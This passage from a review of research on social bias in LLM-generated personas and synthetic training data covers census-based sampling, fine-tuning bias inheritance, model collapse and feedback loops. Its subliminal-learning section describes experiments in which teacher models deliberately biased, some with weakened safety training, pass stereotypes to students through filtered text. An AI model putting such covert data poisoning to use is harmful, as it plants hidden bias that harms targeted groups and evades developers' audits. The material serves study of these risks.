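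As the personas became more detailed, their opinions also shifted. They increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper one that was worse for the environment, humanities degrees to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. These preferences came from 20 questions with no real answers for comparison, so they can't show whether the shift made the personas less accurate. The team also ran 500 questions from Pew surveys, which do have real answers, and found that the type of persona affected accuracy much more on some topics than on others.

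The experiment isolates the effect of the added text well, because the demographics came from the same census data throughout. The team also gave each model's personas to all the other models and saw the same general pattern, so the drift isn't just a model's response to its own writing. Yi-34B was an exception, leaning strongly to the right in its simulation of the 2020 election.

The reason for the drift is less certain. Li and colleagues found that descriptive personas had a more positive and subjective tone. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, while hardship was largely absent. They suggest that this tone leads to progressive answers, but they did not test this by rewriting the personas in a flatter tone. They also did not compare the personas with equally long descriptions of real people, which would show whether the drift comes from what models write or from how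 they react to any detailed description.

*MetaPersona* (2026) reports a similar problem with a newer model. GPT-5.2 predicted people's scores, from 0 to 1, on a test of how well they recognise misinformation. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.310 when it received only demographics and 0.352 when it also received a backstory. The paper's own method, which builds personas from social science research relevant to the task, reduced the error to 0.270, so more detail can help if it is relevant to the task.

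### Real detail and political caricature

Prompts that include details from real people can also lead models to exaggerate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US election. Six models replied to the same posts as the real users. One prompt gave the model only a score for the user's political leaning. The other gave the username, the biography and 30 of the user's posts.

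The longer, more detailed prompt made the simulated users more consistent but also more partisan. DeepSeek's replies on behalf of Republicans matched their politics about 45% of the time with the short prompt and 95% with the long one. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

The models also overused emojis and hashtags associated with each side. About 13% of real posts contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, whereas Mistral used them in over 49% of cases. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's posts as in real ones, and hashtags such as #MAGA were up to 10 to 15 times as common. About 5% of real users' replies were toxic, and Gemini models given the longer prompt wrote toxic replies more often. The models caricatured users on both sides, but those on the right more often.

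Nudo and colleagues argue that training teaches models to give extra weight to slogans and labels because these words are good predictors of the surrounding text. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they tested no base models or alternative training. They also suggest that prompt design isn't responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences in results between their two prompts. The 30 example posts in the prompt came from a collection about the election, so they made people seem more preoccupied with politics than they probably were.

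### The format of the prompt

Lutz and colleagues examined prompts more systematically. They reviewed 47 papers and found three common ways of assigning a role: telling the model who it is ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asking it to think of someone, and giving it an interview in which the person has already stated their race and gender. They combined these with three ways of conveying identity: a plain description, a form-like list of categories, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". Five open models then wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies for 15 combinations of race and gender, using all nine prompt formats.

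Prompts that used names or an interview format produced the fewest marked words in every model. They also reduced the share of Black personas that mentioned strength or resilience, and in most models made the texts within a group more varied. The effect was large for some groups. When an English prompt asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were in other languages. In the interview format, all of them were in English.

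The models and groups stayed the same, so the prompt's wording must have caused these differences. It is one of the most clearly isolated causes of skew, and the easiest to change.

Names convey identity less clearly than a description does, though, and some of the improvement may come from models not noticing the identity a name implies. Models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and described one Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. Names also did little to improve accuracy on survey questions. For OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate model, the average distance from real answers was 0.14 with names in every format, and 0.12 when an interview stated race and gender outright. Random answers scored 0.25, and two of the larger models did worse than that under some or all formats.

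### Drawing the attributes from real data

The most direct way to correct the demographics is to draw them from official figures before the model writes anything, as NVIDIA does for Nemotron-Personas. Greco and colleagues report that when NVIDIA had a language model generate the US population by itself, it failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages, let alone education by place and sex.

The quality of the personas depends on what kind of data the developer has. Published census tables mostly give totals for one or two attributes at a time, while microdata, the anonymised records of individual respondents, preserve the combinations. *PERSONA* (2024) therefore sampled attributes from the individual records of the American Community Survey, so that age, income and education came from the same person. A survey such as the German General Social Survey can add opinions and values, which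 a census doesn't ask about. But real records cover only what respondents were asked, and *PERSONA* reports that the remaining personal details were difficult to generate by fixed rules.

Developers can also correct a dataset after generating it by giving some personas more weight than others. If a group makes up 2% of the personas and 2.5% of the population, each persona in that group gets a weight of 1.25. Song and Hong did this for the Korean edition of Nemotron-Personas, using 204 groups defined by sex, age and province. The method worked because no group was empty and no weight was extreme. A related method, raking, adjusts the weights until the totals for each attribute match those of the population. The dataset's distance from official figures varied with the month chosen for comparison, and raking cut that variation to about a fifth of its original size.

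Weighting personas is easy, but it corrects only for the attributes used in the weights. If the model makes every rural grandmother sound alike, giving those personas more weight doesn't make them more varied. Song and Hong cite a study of simulated Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error.

### Correct totals with wrong combinations

A dataset can match official figures for every attribute separately and still get the combinations of attributes wrong. For example, a real workforce of 1,000 might include 500 women and 100 construction labourers, with only four women among the labourers. If software draws sex and occupation independently, about 50 of the labourers will be women. The dataset will still have 500 women and 100 labourers, so checking the totals won't reveal the error.

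Something like this happened in Nemotron-Personas. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, audited the Korean edition. Its documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation independently, without interactions. Bae compared the resulting jobs with official labour statistics:

| Occupational group | Women among the personas (%) | Women in official statistics (%) |
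|---|---|---|
| Managers | 39.5 | 18.8 |
| Craft workers | 24.9 | 11.1 |
| Machine operators | 29.3 | 9.7 |
| Professionals | 49.0 | 48.3 |
| Clerical workers | 40.9 | 52.8 |

The personas are less segregated by sex than real Korean workers. This is the opposite of exaggerating stereotypes, but it would still mislead anyone simulating the labour market.

Other combinations failed too. Only 1.1% of male personas aged 19 to 25 were on active military service, although conscription puts the real share at about 26% to 29% for men aged 19 to 22. Only 40% of personas with education degrees worked in professional jobs, compared with 83% in a graduate survey. That survey covers recent graduates from an earlier year, but restricting the personas to young graduates did not close the gap. Names did fit the personas' birth years, and marital status fitted their sex reasonably well.

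In the US edition, about half of construction labourers were women, close to what drawing sex and occupation independently would give. The real share is 4%. Bae found few or no such problems in the editions for France and Brazil, but had to use broader job categories for them, which can hide errors.

The size of the Korean gap depends on how one sorts the dataset's 2,120 job titles into official groups. With Bae's automatic rules, the association between sex and occupation was 58% as strong as in reality. After a manual review of 757 titles, it was 71% to 73% as strong, just above the 70% threshold Bae had set for failure. Women were still overrepresented in male-dominated jobs under both methods. Bae had no access to the generation logs, so the independence assumptions are the likely but unproven cause.

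The usual remedy is to draw attributes in order, each depending on some of those before it. Software might draw age first, then education given age, then occupation given education and sex. The probability of a complete person is then

P(person) = ∏ P(attribute | the attributes it depends on)

where the product runs over all attributes. *MatrAIx* uses this method for its 1,290 attributes, and adds rules that exclude incompatible combinations. It links two attributes only if a source directly reports how one depends on the other. This is cautious, but many real connections have no published table, and the method leaves those out. Nor does getting every pair right guarantee the larger combinations. A dataset could have the right number of female managers and of managers under 30, yet far too many female managers under 30.

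### Why the wording stays biased

The probability of generating a particular persona has two parts:

P(attributes, text) = P(attributes) × P(text | attributes)

Census sampling replaces the first part. The second still comes from the model, with whatever associations it has learned.

Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues measured the gender bias that remains when a tool draws a persona's attributes at random, using probabilities the user sets, and a model turns them into a description. In 1,000 personas with a balanced gender setting, "resilient" appeared 110 times for women and 45 for men, "dynamic" 297 times for women and 151 for men, and "financial" 46 times for women and 75 for men. The team calls the bias marginal because no adjective's share of the total differed by more than about two percentage points. But any single adjective makes up only a small share of a text, and another model could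 still learn that a word is twice as common for one gender.

They propose adding attributes such as "analytical" equally often for men and women, so that the model fills in fewer of its own associations, but they did not test this. In their procedure, a model first discards any persona whose attributes seem contradictory or highly improbable. If it discards male midwives as improbable, the filter will undo some of the balance that the random draw created.

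### Asking for diversity, or for a distribution

There is little good evidence that asking a model to be fair works, though it is easier than collecting census data. Li and colleagues asked for "unbiased" and "diverse" personas in their prompts, but the opinions still drifted. They also tried several ways of asking for neutrality in the survey prompt, with no substantial effect. A similar instruction brought no significant improvement in the Persona Brainstorm Audit.

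Asking for "diverse" personas may fail partly because each request is separate. A model that writes one nurse at a time has no record of the last hundred, so it can't balance the number of men and women. The word "diverse" also doesn't specify a target, so a model could satisfy it by making every engineer a woman, which replaces one modal persona with another.

A more specific approach is to request several answers at once, each with a probability. For example, a developer could ask for five different nurses and how common each is, then have software pick one at random using those probabilities. If the model gives male nurses a 12% share, about 12% of the personas will be men, even if the model would have produced only women when asked for one nurse at a time. This method makes outputs longer and adds a sampling step.

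This might work. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B was good at identifying a group's majority opinion even though its probabilities were far too extreme, so a model may contain useful information about a population that single answers don't show. But the model also generates the percentages it states, so they can be wrong or stereotyped. Developers can check them against official statistics where these exist, but then they could sample from the statistics instead. The method would be most useful for attributes that no census or survey covers, where errors are also hardest to detect.

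## What a model learns from one round of synthetic data

A model fine-tuned on biographies in which almost every nurse is a woman might write female nurses almost every time. It might also become worse at recognising male nurses or suggest different salaries for people in other jobs, or it might barely change. Researchers test this by mixing generated text with human-written text in known proportions, training a model on the mixture once, and comparing it with a model trained on human text alone.

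### An experiment on bias inheritance

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, gave bias inheritance its name. (They are a different team from the Li, Chen and colleagues who simulated elections with personas.) They had Llama 3.1 8B generate text, mixed it with human-written data, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. Their "bias ratio" is the generated share of the training set:

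γ = generated examples / all examples

Generated text made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training set. The set stayed at 3,600 examples in the gender experiments and 2,833 in the culture experiments, so generated text replaced human text.

For gender, the human-written data were real biographies of people in six professions, half of them women, and the model learned to name each person's profession. For culture, the data were survey questions with the typical answers of people from Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures. The team then used six types of prompt to generate biased text. These are the versions for biographies:

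| Type of prompt | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A biography of a female professor |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A biography of a 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A biography of a person named João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A man and a woman are professors at the same university; a biography of the outstanding one |
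| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same, with an age and a culture for each person |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same, with only a name for each person |

A seventh, "neutral" prompt gave only the profession. Labels such as "neutral" describe the prompts, not any measured bias in the generated text. The experiment tests the effect of whatever stereotypes the model adds, since asking for a biography of a female professor isn't biased in itself.

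The team tested the fine-tuned models on ten tasks. Three concerned gender: naming the profession in a real biography, choosing a job candidate from eight names, and recommending a salary. The other seven concerned culture. Four were only indirectly related to bias (detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam and vulgar language), and two were directly related (detecting biased statements and abuse). In the last, the models wrote stories about characters with names from each culture.

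On the biography task, accuracy rose for men and fell for women with every type of prompt and every share of generated text. Recommended salaries rose for both, but more for men, except after training on text from contrastive implicit prompts. In hiring, candidates with Spanish names did better, men more so than women, while candidates with Arabic names did worse.

The results for culture were mixed. With 10% or 20% generated text, the models generally got better at the indirectly related tasks. They got worse at detecting biased statements and abuse, and the decline grew with the share of generated text. Stories about Arabic characters contained more negative adjectives when the share was 20% or 50%, while stories about Spanish characters contained fewer.

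Overall, the contrastive explicit and contextual implicit prompts did the most harm, but in hiring the neutral prompt produced the largest disparities. This matters because a developer who wants a set of personas may well specify only a profession.

The direction of the effect depended on the model. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, also raised men's salaries more than women's, and the gap generally widened with model size. A DeepSeek model of similar size did the opposite. GPT-4o mini did too, in a larger experiment with 89,600 examples, half of them generated. It recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and chose fewer men. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini's earlier training in fairness made it favour women and that the generated text strengthened this tendency, but they did not test this explanation.

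The experiment shows that one round of training on generated text can change how a model treats different groups. It can't show how much of the change comes from bias in the text, because it included no comparison with an equal amount of unbiased generated text. Some of the harm may come from replacing human writing with a model's writing.

### Three explanations and three remedies

Li and colleagues explain the harm by three mismatches, or "misalignments":

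- **Values.** Llama's answers to the survey questions differed from people's answers, and the difference was larger for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Portuguese and Spanish ones.
- **Groups.** The neutral prompt produced unequal numbers of men and women.
- **Data distributions.** In most cases, the embeddings of generated and human-written text were far apart.

Llama generated more women than men for every profession except architect, yet the fine-tuned model became less accurate on women's biographies, so a shortage of women in the generated text can't explain the drop. The generated women may have been too similar to each other, or too unlike real women, for the model to learn anything useful from them.

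Each remedy targets one of the mismatches. The first puts a warning in front of generated text, saying that it may contain bias. The second masks names and cultural labels and replaces words such as "she" with "they". The third adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = (average embedding of human-written examples − average embedding of generated examples)²

All three remedies reduced the loss of accuracy on women's biographies, and the warning generally worked best. The penalty worked best for hiring and salaries, which somewhat supports the explanation based on data distributions. But when half the data was generated, the penalty did not fully undo the harm from some types of prompt. Masking was the weakest remedy for gender bias, probably because stereotypes remain in the rest of the text. None of the remedies worked consistently on the stories about different cultures.

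### Why the new model may not resemble its data

Fine-tuning passes on bias by adjusting weights that the model also uses for everything else, not by storing a dataset's proportions and reproducing them. These adjustments can affect a group in several ways. The simplest is that the model learns an association from the data, such as "she" after "nurse".

A model can also lose accuracy on a group that rarely appears in the data. Suppose 95 of 100 surgeons in a training set are men. Training reduces the average error, and a model can keep that error low by learning what the male surgeons' biographies have in common, even if it then fails to identify some of the five women as surgeons. The model would then have an equal-opportunity gap even if the training set contained no claim that women can't be surgeons.

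Finally, training can change how a model behaves on tasks that never mention the group. In the hiring test, candidates with Arabic names did worse after the model was trained on almost any type of generated biography, including types whose prompts didn't mention culture.

Fine-tuning can even shift a model's bias in the opposite direction from the bias in its training data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* examined the 2.1 million examples used to fine-tune a version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights. Most of the 15 occupations in the study appeared more often with men than with women. Across all the examples, female nouns and pronouns outnumbered male ones, but only by 7.7%. Yet after fine-tuning, the model's odds of making a worker female were 2.31 times as high as before, and by the end of post-training they were 3.14 times as high.

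Part of the first increase may come from a change in the prompt, since the base model completed a first-person text while the later versions followed an instruction to write a story. But the odds kept rising in the later stages, when the prompt stayed the same. Counting men and women in a training set is therefore a poor way to predict what a model will do.

When the prompt stated the person's gender, fine-tuning also made the stories more varied, by at least 0.69 standard deviations for stories about men but only 0.27 for stories about women.

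### Balanced data that yield an unfair classifier

Equalizing groups' rates of good outcomes in the data before training may not be enough either. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, warn about "naively fair" data, in which these rates are equal but which still produce an unfair classifier. A developer could create such data by duplicating the records of high-earning women until women in the data are as likely as men to earn a high income. The three researchers cite earlier research for this warning and did not test it themselves.

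One reason for the problem is that other attributes can stand in for gender. Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup (2021), in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, illustrate this with an artificial attribute that applies to 90% of women and 10% of men. In generated personas, a word such as "warm" could play the same role. Imagine 100 women and 100 men, with 50 managers in each group:

| Personas | Managers | Not managers |
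|---|---|---|
| Women described as warm | 40 | 50 |
| Women not described as warm | 10 | 0 |
| Men described as warm | 0 | 10 |
| Men not described as warm | 50 | 40 |

An auditor who checked only gender and job would find perfect balance. But 60 of the 100 people not described as warm are managers, compared with 40 of the 100 described that way. A classifier that predicts the more likely job from this word alone will therefore label as managers the 90 men and 10 women not described as warm.

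Telling the classifier each person's gender wouldn't help. It would estimate a 44% chance that a woman described as warm is a manager, and a 56% chance for a man not described as warm, so a 50% cut-off would still select 10 women and 90 men. A 40% cut-off would select all 100 women and the same 90 men. Because the result depends so much on the cut-off, Krchova and colleagues aim for equal selection rates at every cut-off.

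The researchers tested their method on US census records in which 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes. Averaged over all cut-offs, classifiers trained on uncorrected synthetic records selected men at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than women, almost exactly the same gap as with the real records. The full correction reduced the gap to between 1 and 2 points, even though the test records were real and uncorrected. It also made the classifiers somewhat less accurate.

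Both studies come from MOSTLY AI, a company that makes synthetic data software, and both use tables instead of text. Controlling every stand-in for gender is much harder in a biography, where any word or combination of words could serve as one.

### Traits passed through unrelated text

In all these cases, an auditor could in principle find the bias by reading the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a case where that seems impossible, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose the owl.

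Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer required the teacher and student to share a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed explanation in which raising the probability of "owl" inside a model also raises the probabilities of certain unrelated tokens, including some numbers. Another base model would presumably have different links between tokens, so the same numbers would have little effect on it. Later experiments have found some transfer between different base models, but it is much weaker.

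The effect can also weaken or disappear when the prompt, training method or model changes. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) as the training. Without that prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% before training. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights, and they never saw it in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

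Feng and colleagues confirmed that restricting the training makes the effect stronger. After training on about 26,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. But they found that the trait can also transfer when all the weights are trained, if there are far more distinct examples. Developers often train on millions of examples, so the earlier failures don't rule out an effect in practice.

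Only one published test seems to have looked for social bias rather than a harmless trait such as a love of owls. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased teacher models against particular groups. They removed every generated text that referred to the targeted group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned student models on the rest. They then tested the students on BBQ questions for which the correct answer is that it's impossible to know, and scored how far the students chose stereotyped answers instead, up to a maximum of 100.

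After training on stories, the average score rose by 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for Mistral 7B and 16 for OLMo 2 7B. Each average combines the highest scores reached during training, so the typical effect was smaller. Code had a weaker effect, and maths problems had almost none. The effect was again stronger when the teacher and student shared a base model. When the stories came from a Llama teacher, Mistral's increase was only about a third as large, and OLMo's score fell slightly.

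The team fine-tuned its teachers to weaken their safety training and gave them biased instructions, so the comparison tests are the most relevant to ordinary synthetic data. When an ordinary teacher received the same instructions, its text lowered Llama's score by 3 to 8 points. Without biased instructions, stories from an ordinary teacher changed the score by less than 1 point, while stories from a teacher with weakened safety training raised it by about 5. The study shows that someone could pass on a social bias this way on purpose, but it found no sign that an ordinary model does so by accident. Personas are more likely to transmit bias through what they openly contain, such as names, jobs and descriptions.

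### The missing test

The concern about personas in training data depends on whether a model trained on them becomes more biased than it otherwise would. To test this directly, researchers would train one model on persona-based data and another on similar data made without personas, then measure social bias in both. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published for a large persona collection such as Persona Hub.

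The closest substitute is the gender part of the study by Li and colleagues, because its generated biographies are short personas. Their results make it plausible that personas can pass on bias. But the team measured accuracy, hiring and salaries and did not have the fine-tuned models write new personas, so the results don't show whether the skew in the generated people grew, shrank or stayed the same. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) also trains models on generated biographies, but over repeated rounds.

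Other projects train on persona-based data without measuring stereotypes. *PersonaHate* (2026) used personas to generate hate speech aimed at 34 identity groups, then trained detectors on 67,000 examples balanced across the groups. The detectors improved, including for groups they had handled badly before. This shows that persona-based data can help the people it describes when developers design it for that purpose, but a model that detects hate speech well can still hold stereotypes, for example about nurses. *FSPO* (2025) uses invented people's preferences to teach models to personalise their answers. It addresses the worry about stereotypes by arguing that its random choices produce varied personas, and it prints three as examples.

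Some indirect evidence comes from open models whose developers have published their training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) used about 250,000 personas to generate prompts for maths, coding and following precise instructions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, included about 230 million tokens of maths problems generated from personas.

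*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured stereotypes at many points in OLMo 2's training, using CrowS-Pairs and a similar set of sentences. In the smallest model, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining. Overall scores then changed little through mid-training and post-training, so the persona-based maths problems caused no obvious jump.

This is weak reassurance. The maths problems were a small part of mid-training, which included a single synthetic maths dataset of 6.5 billion tokens, and nobody trained a version of the model without them. Maths problems also contain little information about the people in them. Finally, the tests compare pairs of sentences, and Lum and colleagues found that a similar short test poorly predicted bias in generated personas.

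A proper experiment would also need several training runs for each dataset. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, and the models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning may be less sensitive to chance, but a difference of two or three points between one model trained on personas and one trained without them would be very weak evidence that the personas had an effect.

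## Why bias might grow, drift or settle over repeated rounds

One round of training on synthetic text may change a model only slightly. If the new model then writes the next dataset, small changes can add up, cancel out or level off. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which predict different outcomes for the same bias.

A toy case shows how growth, drift and settling differ. A source model gives each engineer it invents a 20% chance of being a woman. In every round, the current model writes a set of engineer personas from the same prompt, and the next model learns the proportions in that set. The percentages calculated from this case are illustrations, not estimates for any real model.

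### Model collapse

Much of the theory comes from research on model collapse. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises a 2024 *Nature* paper in which Shumailov and colleagues reported that indiscriminate training on generated data makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. The tails are the rare content, such as unusual jobs or uncommon combinations of attributes. Shumailov and colleagues blamed three kinds of error: a finite sample misses rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the full distribution, and training may not find the best fit.

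Researchers disagree about what counts as collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as a decline in performance as successive models train on more and more generated data. Dohmatob and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if more data no longer improve it. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can cause collapse by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the literature, and argue that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training set-ups.

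Collapse and bias can also develop independently. A model may write fluent, varied biographies even though every engineer it generates is a man. The share of women in a model's personas may also stay the same while its text becomes less coherent.

### Losing a group by chance

Suppose a model makes 20% of its engineers women, each round consists of 100 engineers, and the next model reproduces their proportions exactly. The expected number of women is 20, but 16 or 24 would not be unusual. The next model would then start from 16% or 24%, with no tendency to return to 20%.

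The product *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of women, measures how mixed the engineers are. It is highest at an equal split and zero when only one gender remains. On average, each round shrinks it slightly:

expected p′(1 − p′) = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/n)

Here *p*′ is the share of women in the next round. Eventually one gender vanishes. Because the expected share stays at 20%, women vanish in 80% of runs and men in the other 20%. An average over many runs would therefore show no change in bias, even though every run ends with only one gender.

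Biologists call the equivalent process in populations genetic drift. Chazelle and Wang (2016) note in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that psycholinguists first studied chains of learners to find a parallel to the neutral theory of evolution, which attributes much genetic change to chance.

Drift is slow when datasets are large. In the toy case, one gender disappears after about *n* rounds on average, or 100 rounds with 100 engineers and 10,000 rounds with 10,000. Developers who generate millions of personas can ignore drift in the overall share of women.

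A group that makes up only one in 10,000 personas has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 10,000. Once it is gone, pure resampling can't bring it back. A real model might still invent such a person by combining what it learned from other personas, so this simplified example probably overstates how permanent the loss is.

Making the dataset larger every round can also stop the process altogether. Chazelle and Wang proved that, for a broad class of learners, making each training session slightly longer than the last is enough to preserve what the chain has learned. If the toy dataset starts with 100 engineers and grows by 10% a round, *p*(1 − *p*) keeps about 90% of its original value on average, however many rounds follow.

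### Sharpening

Drift favours no group in any one round, but sampling at a temperature below 1 always favours the majority, as in the earlier example of the nurses. If the odds of a female engineer start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, a temperature of 0.7 raises them to the power 1/0.7, which gives 0.14, or a share of 12%. The next model learns that share, and sampling from it at the same temperature lowers the share again, to 6% after two rounds and 2% after three. Dataset size makes no difference, because the decline isn't due to chance.

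Other sampling settings can reduce women's share faster. If software always picks the most likely answer, women disappear in the first round. Nucleus sampling, a common method, keeps only the most likely options that together reach a set probability, often 90%. If women start at 20%, this changes nothing, because men alone don't reach 90%. Combined with a temperature of 0.7, it would leave women at 12% after the first round and remove them in the second, when men's share passes 90%.

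In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) report results that fit this mechanism better than drift. In each round, they trained a small language model from scratch on 10,000 logic expressions, such as "not ( True and False )", then sampled the next round's 10,000 from it at a temperature of 0.8. When each model trained only on the previous model's output, every expression was correct by the sixth round, but by round 39 the model was writing the same expression every time. With a sample this large, drift alone would take thousands of rounds to do this. The early rise in correctness also makes sense if sampling favours the likeliest expressions, although Briesch and colleagues did not test this by varying the temperature.

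Training may also sharpen a distribution, so the majority's share could grow even if developers sample at a temperature of 1. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how standard training can favour majority groups and neglect features specific to a minority.

### The weighted-likelihood argument

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to show that bias can grow without the sampling error that causes drift. They simulated repeated training with probability distributions instead of language models. The "pretraining" data came from a distribution with a mean of 0.6, and the fine-tuning data came from a symmetrical one with a mean of 0.5. They drew 100,000 samples per round to make sampling error negligible.

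Ordinary fitting, which treats every example equally, kept the curve stable over ten rounds. Wang and colleagues then gave each example a weight derived from the previous model:

choose f to maximise Σ w(x) ln f(x)

Here *f* is the new model and *w*(*x*) is the weight of example *x*. The curve now moved towards 0.6 and narrowed every round.

The result is easy to explain if each weight is the previous model's probability for that example. The generated data already contain each kind of example in proportion to its probability, and the weights multiply by that probability again. The new model therefore learns the square of the old probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect. In the toy case, the share of women would fall from 20% to 6% after one round and 0.4% after two.

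The simulation does show that bias can grow without sampling error, but only because the weights build in sharpening. Standard fine-tuning doesn't weight examples this way, so the important question is whether it behaves as if it did. Wang and colleagues support the idea by splitting a model's weights θ into a biased and an unbiased part and calculating

c = (θ_biased / |θ_biased|) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, so a negative *c* means that the next step enlarges the biased part. This assumes that bias lies along a single direction in the weights. It is also close to a restatement of the problem, because it gives no way to predict when *c* will be negative.

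The claim has become weaker since the first version. In that version, from October 2024, Wang and colleagues presented a "Theorem 1" with necessary and sufficient conditions for bias amplification: *c* is negative, and nothing in the training objective counteracts it. In the latest revision of the preprint, from May 2025, they keep the simulation and the argument about *c* but present them in an appendix as "theoretical intuition", without a theorem. They still promise formal conditions in the abstract of the version published in December 2025. The argument is best treated as a hypothesis, which they test on GPT-2 in the same paper.

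### A steady supply of human data

Suppose that half of each round's training data comes from people, and that 20% of the engineers in that half are women. The other half comes from the previous model, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The share of women in the training data is then

q′ = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × s(q)

where *q* is the previous round's share and *s*(*q*) is that share after sharpening. It settles near 13%, where the pull of the human data balances the sharpening. The personas themselves are more skewed than that, because the model sharpens the 13% once more when it writes them. Only about 6% of the generated engineers are women.

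The balance depends heavily on the proportion of human data. Women would settle at about 0.5% of the generated engineers if people wrote a tenth of the data, and at about 10% if people wrote four fifths. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses image generators trained on the same kind of mixture, and finds that one of the approximations in these models alone is enough to cause a progressive drift away from the real data.

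Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general limit for such cases. In their set-up, each round adds *m* examples that people labelled and *k* that the current model labelled to a growing dataset, and developers train a new model on all of it. The limit is

|bias of the model − bias of the human data| ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

Here δ is the most that the model's bias can differ, on average, from the bias of its training data. Each round of training adds an error of up to δ, and roughly a fraction *r* = *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the earlier error carries over through the model's labels. The total error therefore can't exceed δ(1 + *r* + *r*² + …), which equals δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

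With equal amounts of human and generated data, a share can drift by at most 2δ, where δ is the most that sampling can change it in one round. At a temperature of 0.7, δ is 7.9 percentage points, so the share of women in the toy case can't fall more than 15.8 points below 20%. It actually falls by 13.7 points. With four generated examples for every human one, the limit is 39.5 points, which is too loose to be useful here because a 20% share can't fall by more than 20 points. With no human data, there is no limit.

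The crucial condition, which Taori and Hashimoto call uniform faithfulness, is that δ applies to any possible labelling of the same inputs, not just the original one. A model whose outputs behave like samples from its training data meets this condition with a small δ. Their example is a set of photos of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses, in which nothing visible distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. A model that picks the most likely label classifies every new worker as a nurse, whereas one that samples labels classifies two thirds of them as nurses, leaving the proportions unchanged.

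The proof also assumes that δ doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, that the inputs and the human labels keep the same distribution, and that only one model adds to the dataset. For personas, the inputs are the prompts. The limit might therefore apply when a developer reuses one prompt, but not when the models also choose which people to ask for.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit in three settings:

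- **Animal images.** Half the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had grown by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new data, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Both results were well within the limit.
- **People in photos.** In activities that mostly showed women, 70% of the original labels were female, but the first model predicted female 90% of the time. With a δ of at least 20 points, the limit was too loose to be useful. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with half. Activities that mostly showed men became more male at the same time.
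- **Text.** A small GPT-2 model completed sentences, and the team counted quotation marks as a sign of repetition. With nucleus sampling the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per text. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and broke the limit.

The beam search result is consistent with the theorem, because beam search doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Taori and Hashimoto also estimated δ from the first model alone, which can only underestimate it. Other research suggests that overfitting a model to its training data makes its outputs behave more like samples. When Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted their model, beam search ended at 0.8 quotation marks instead of 5.7, but the text became less coherent and the model repeated more of its training data word for word.

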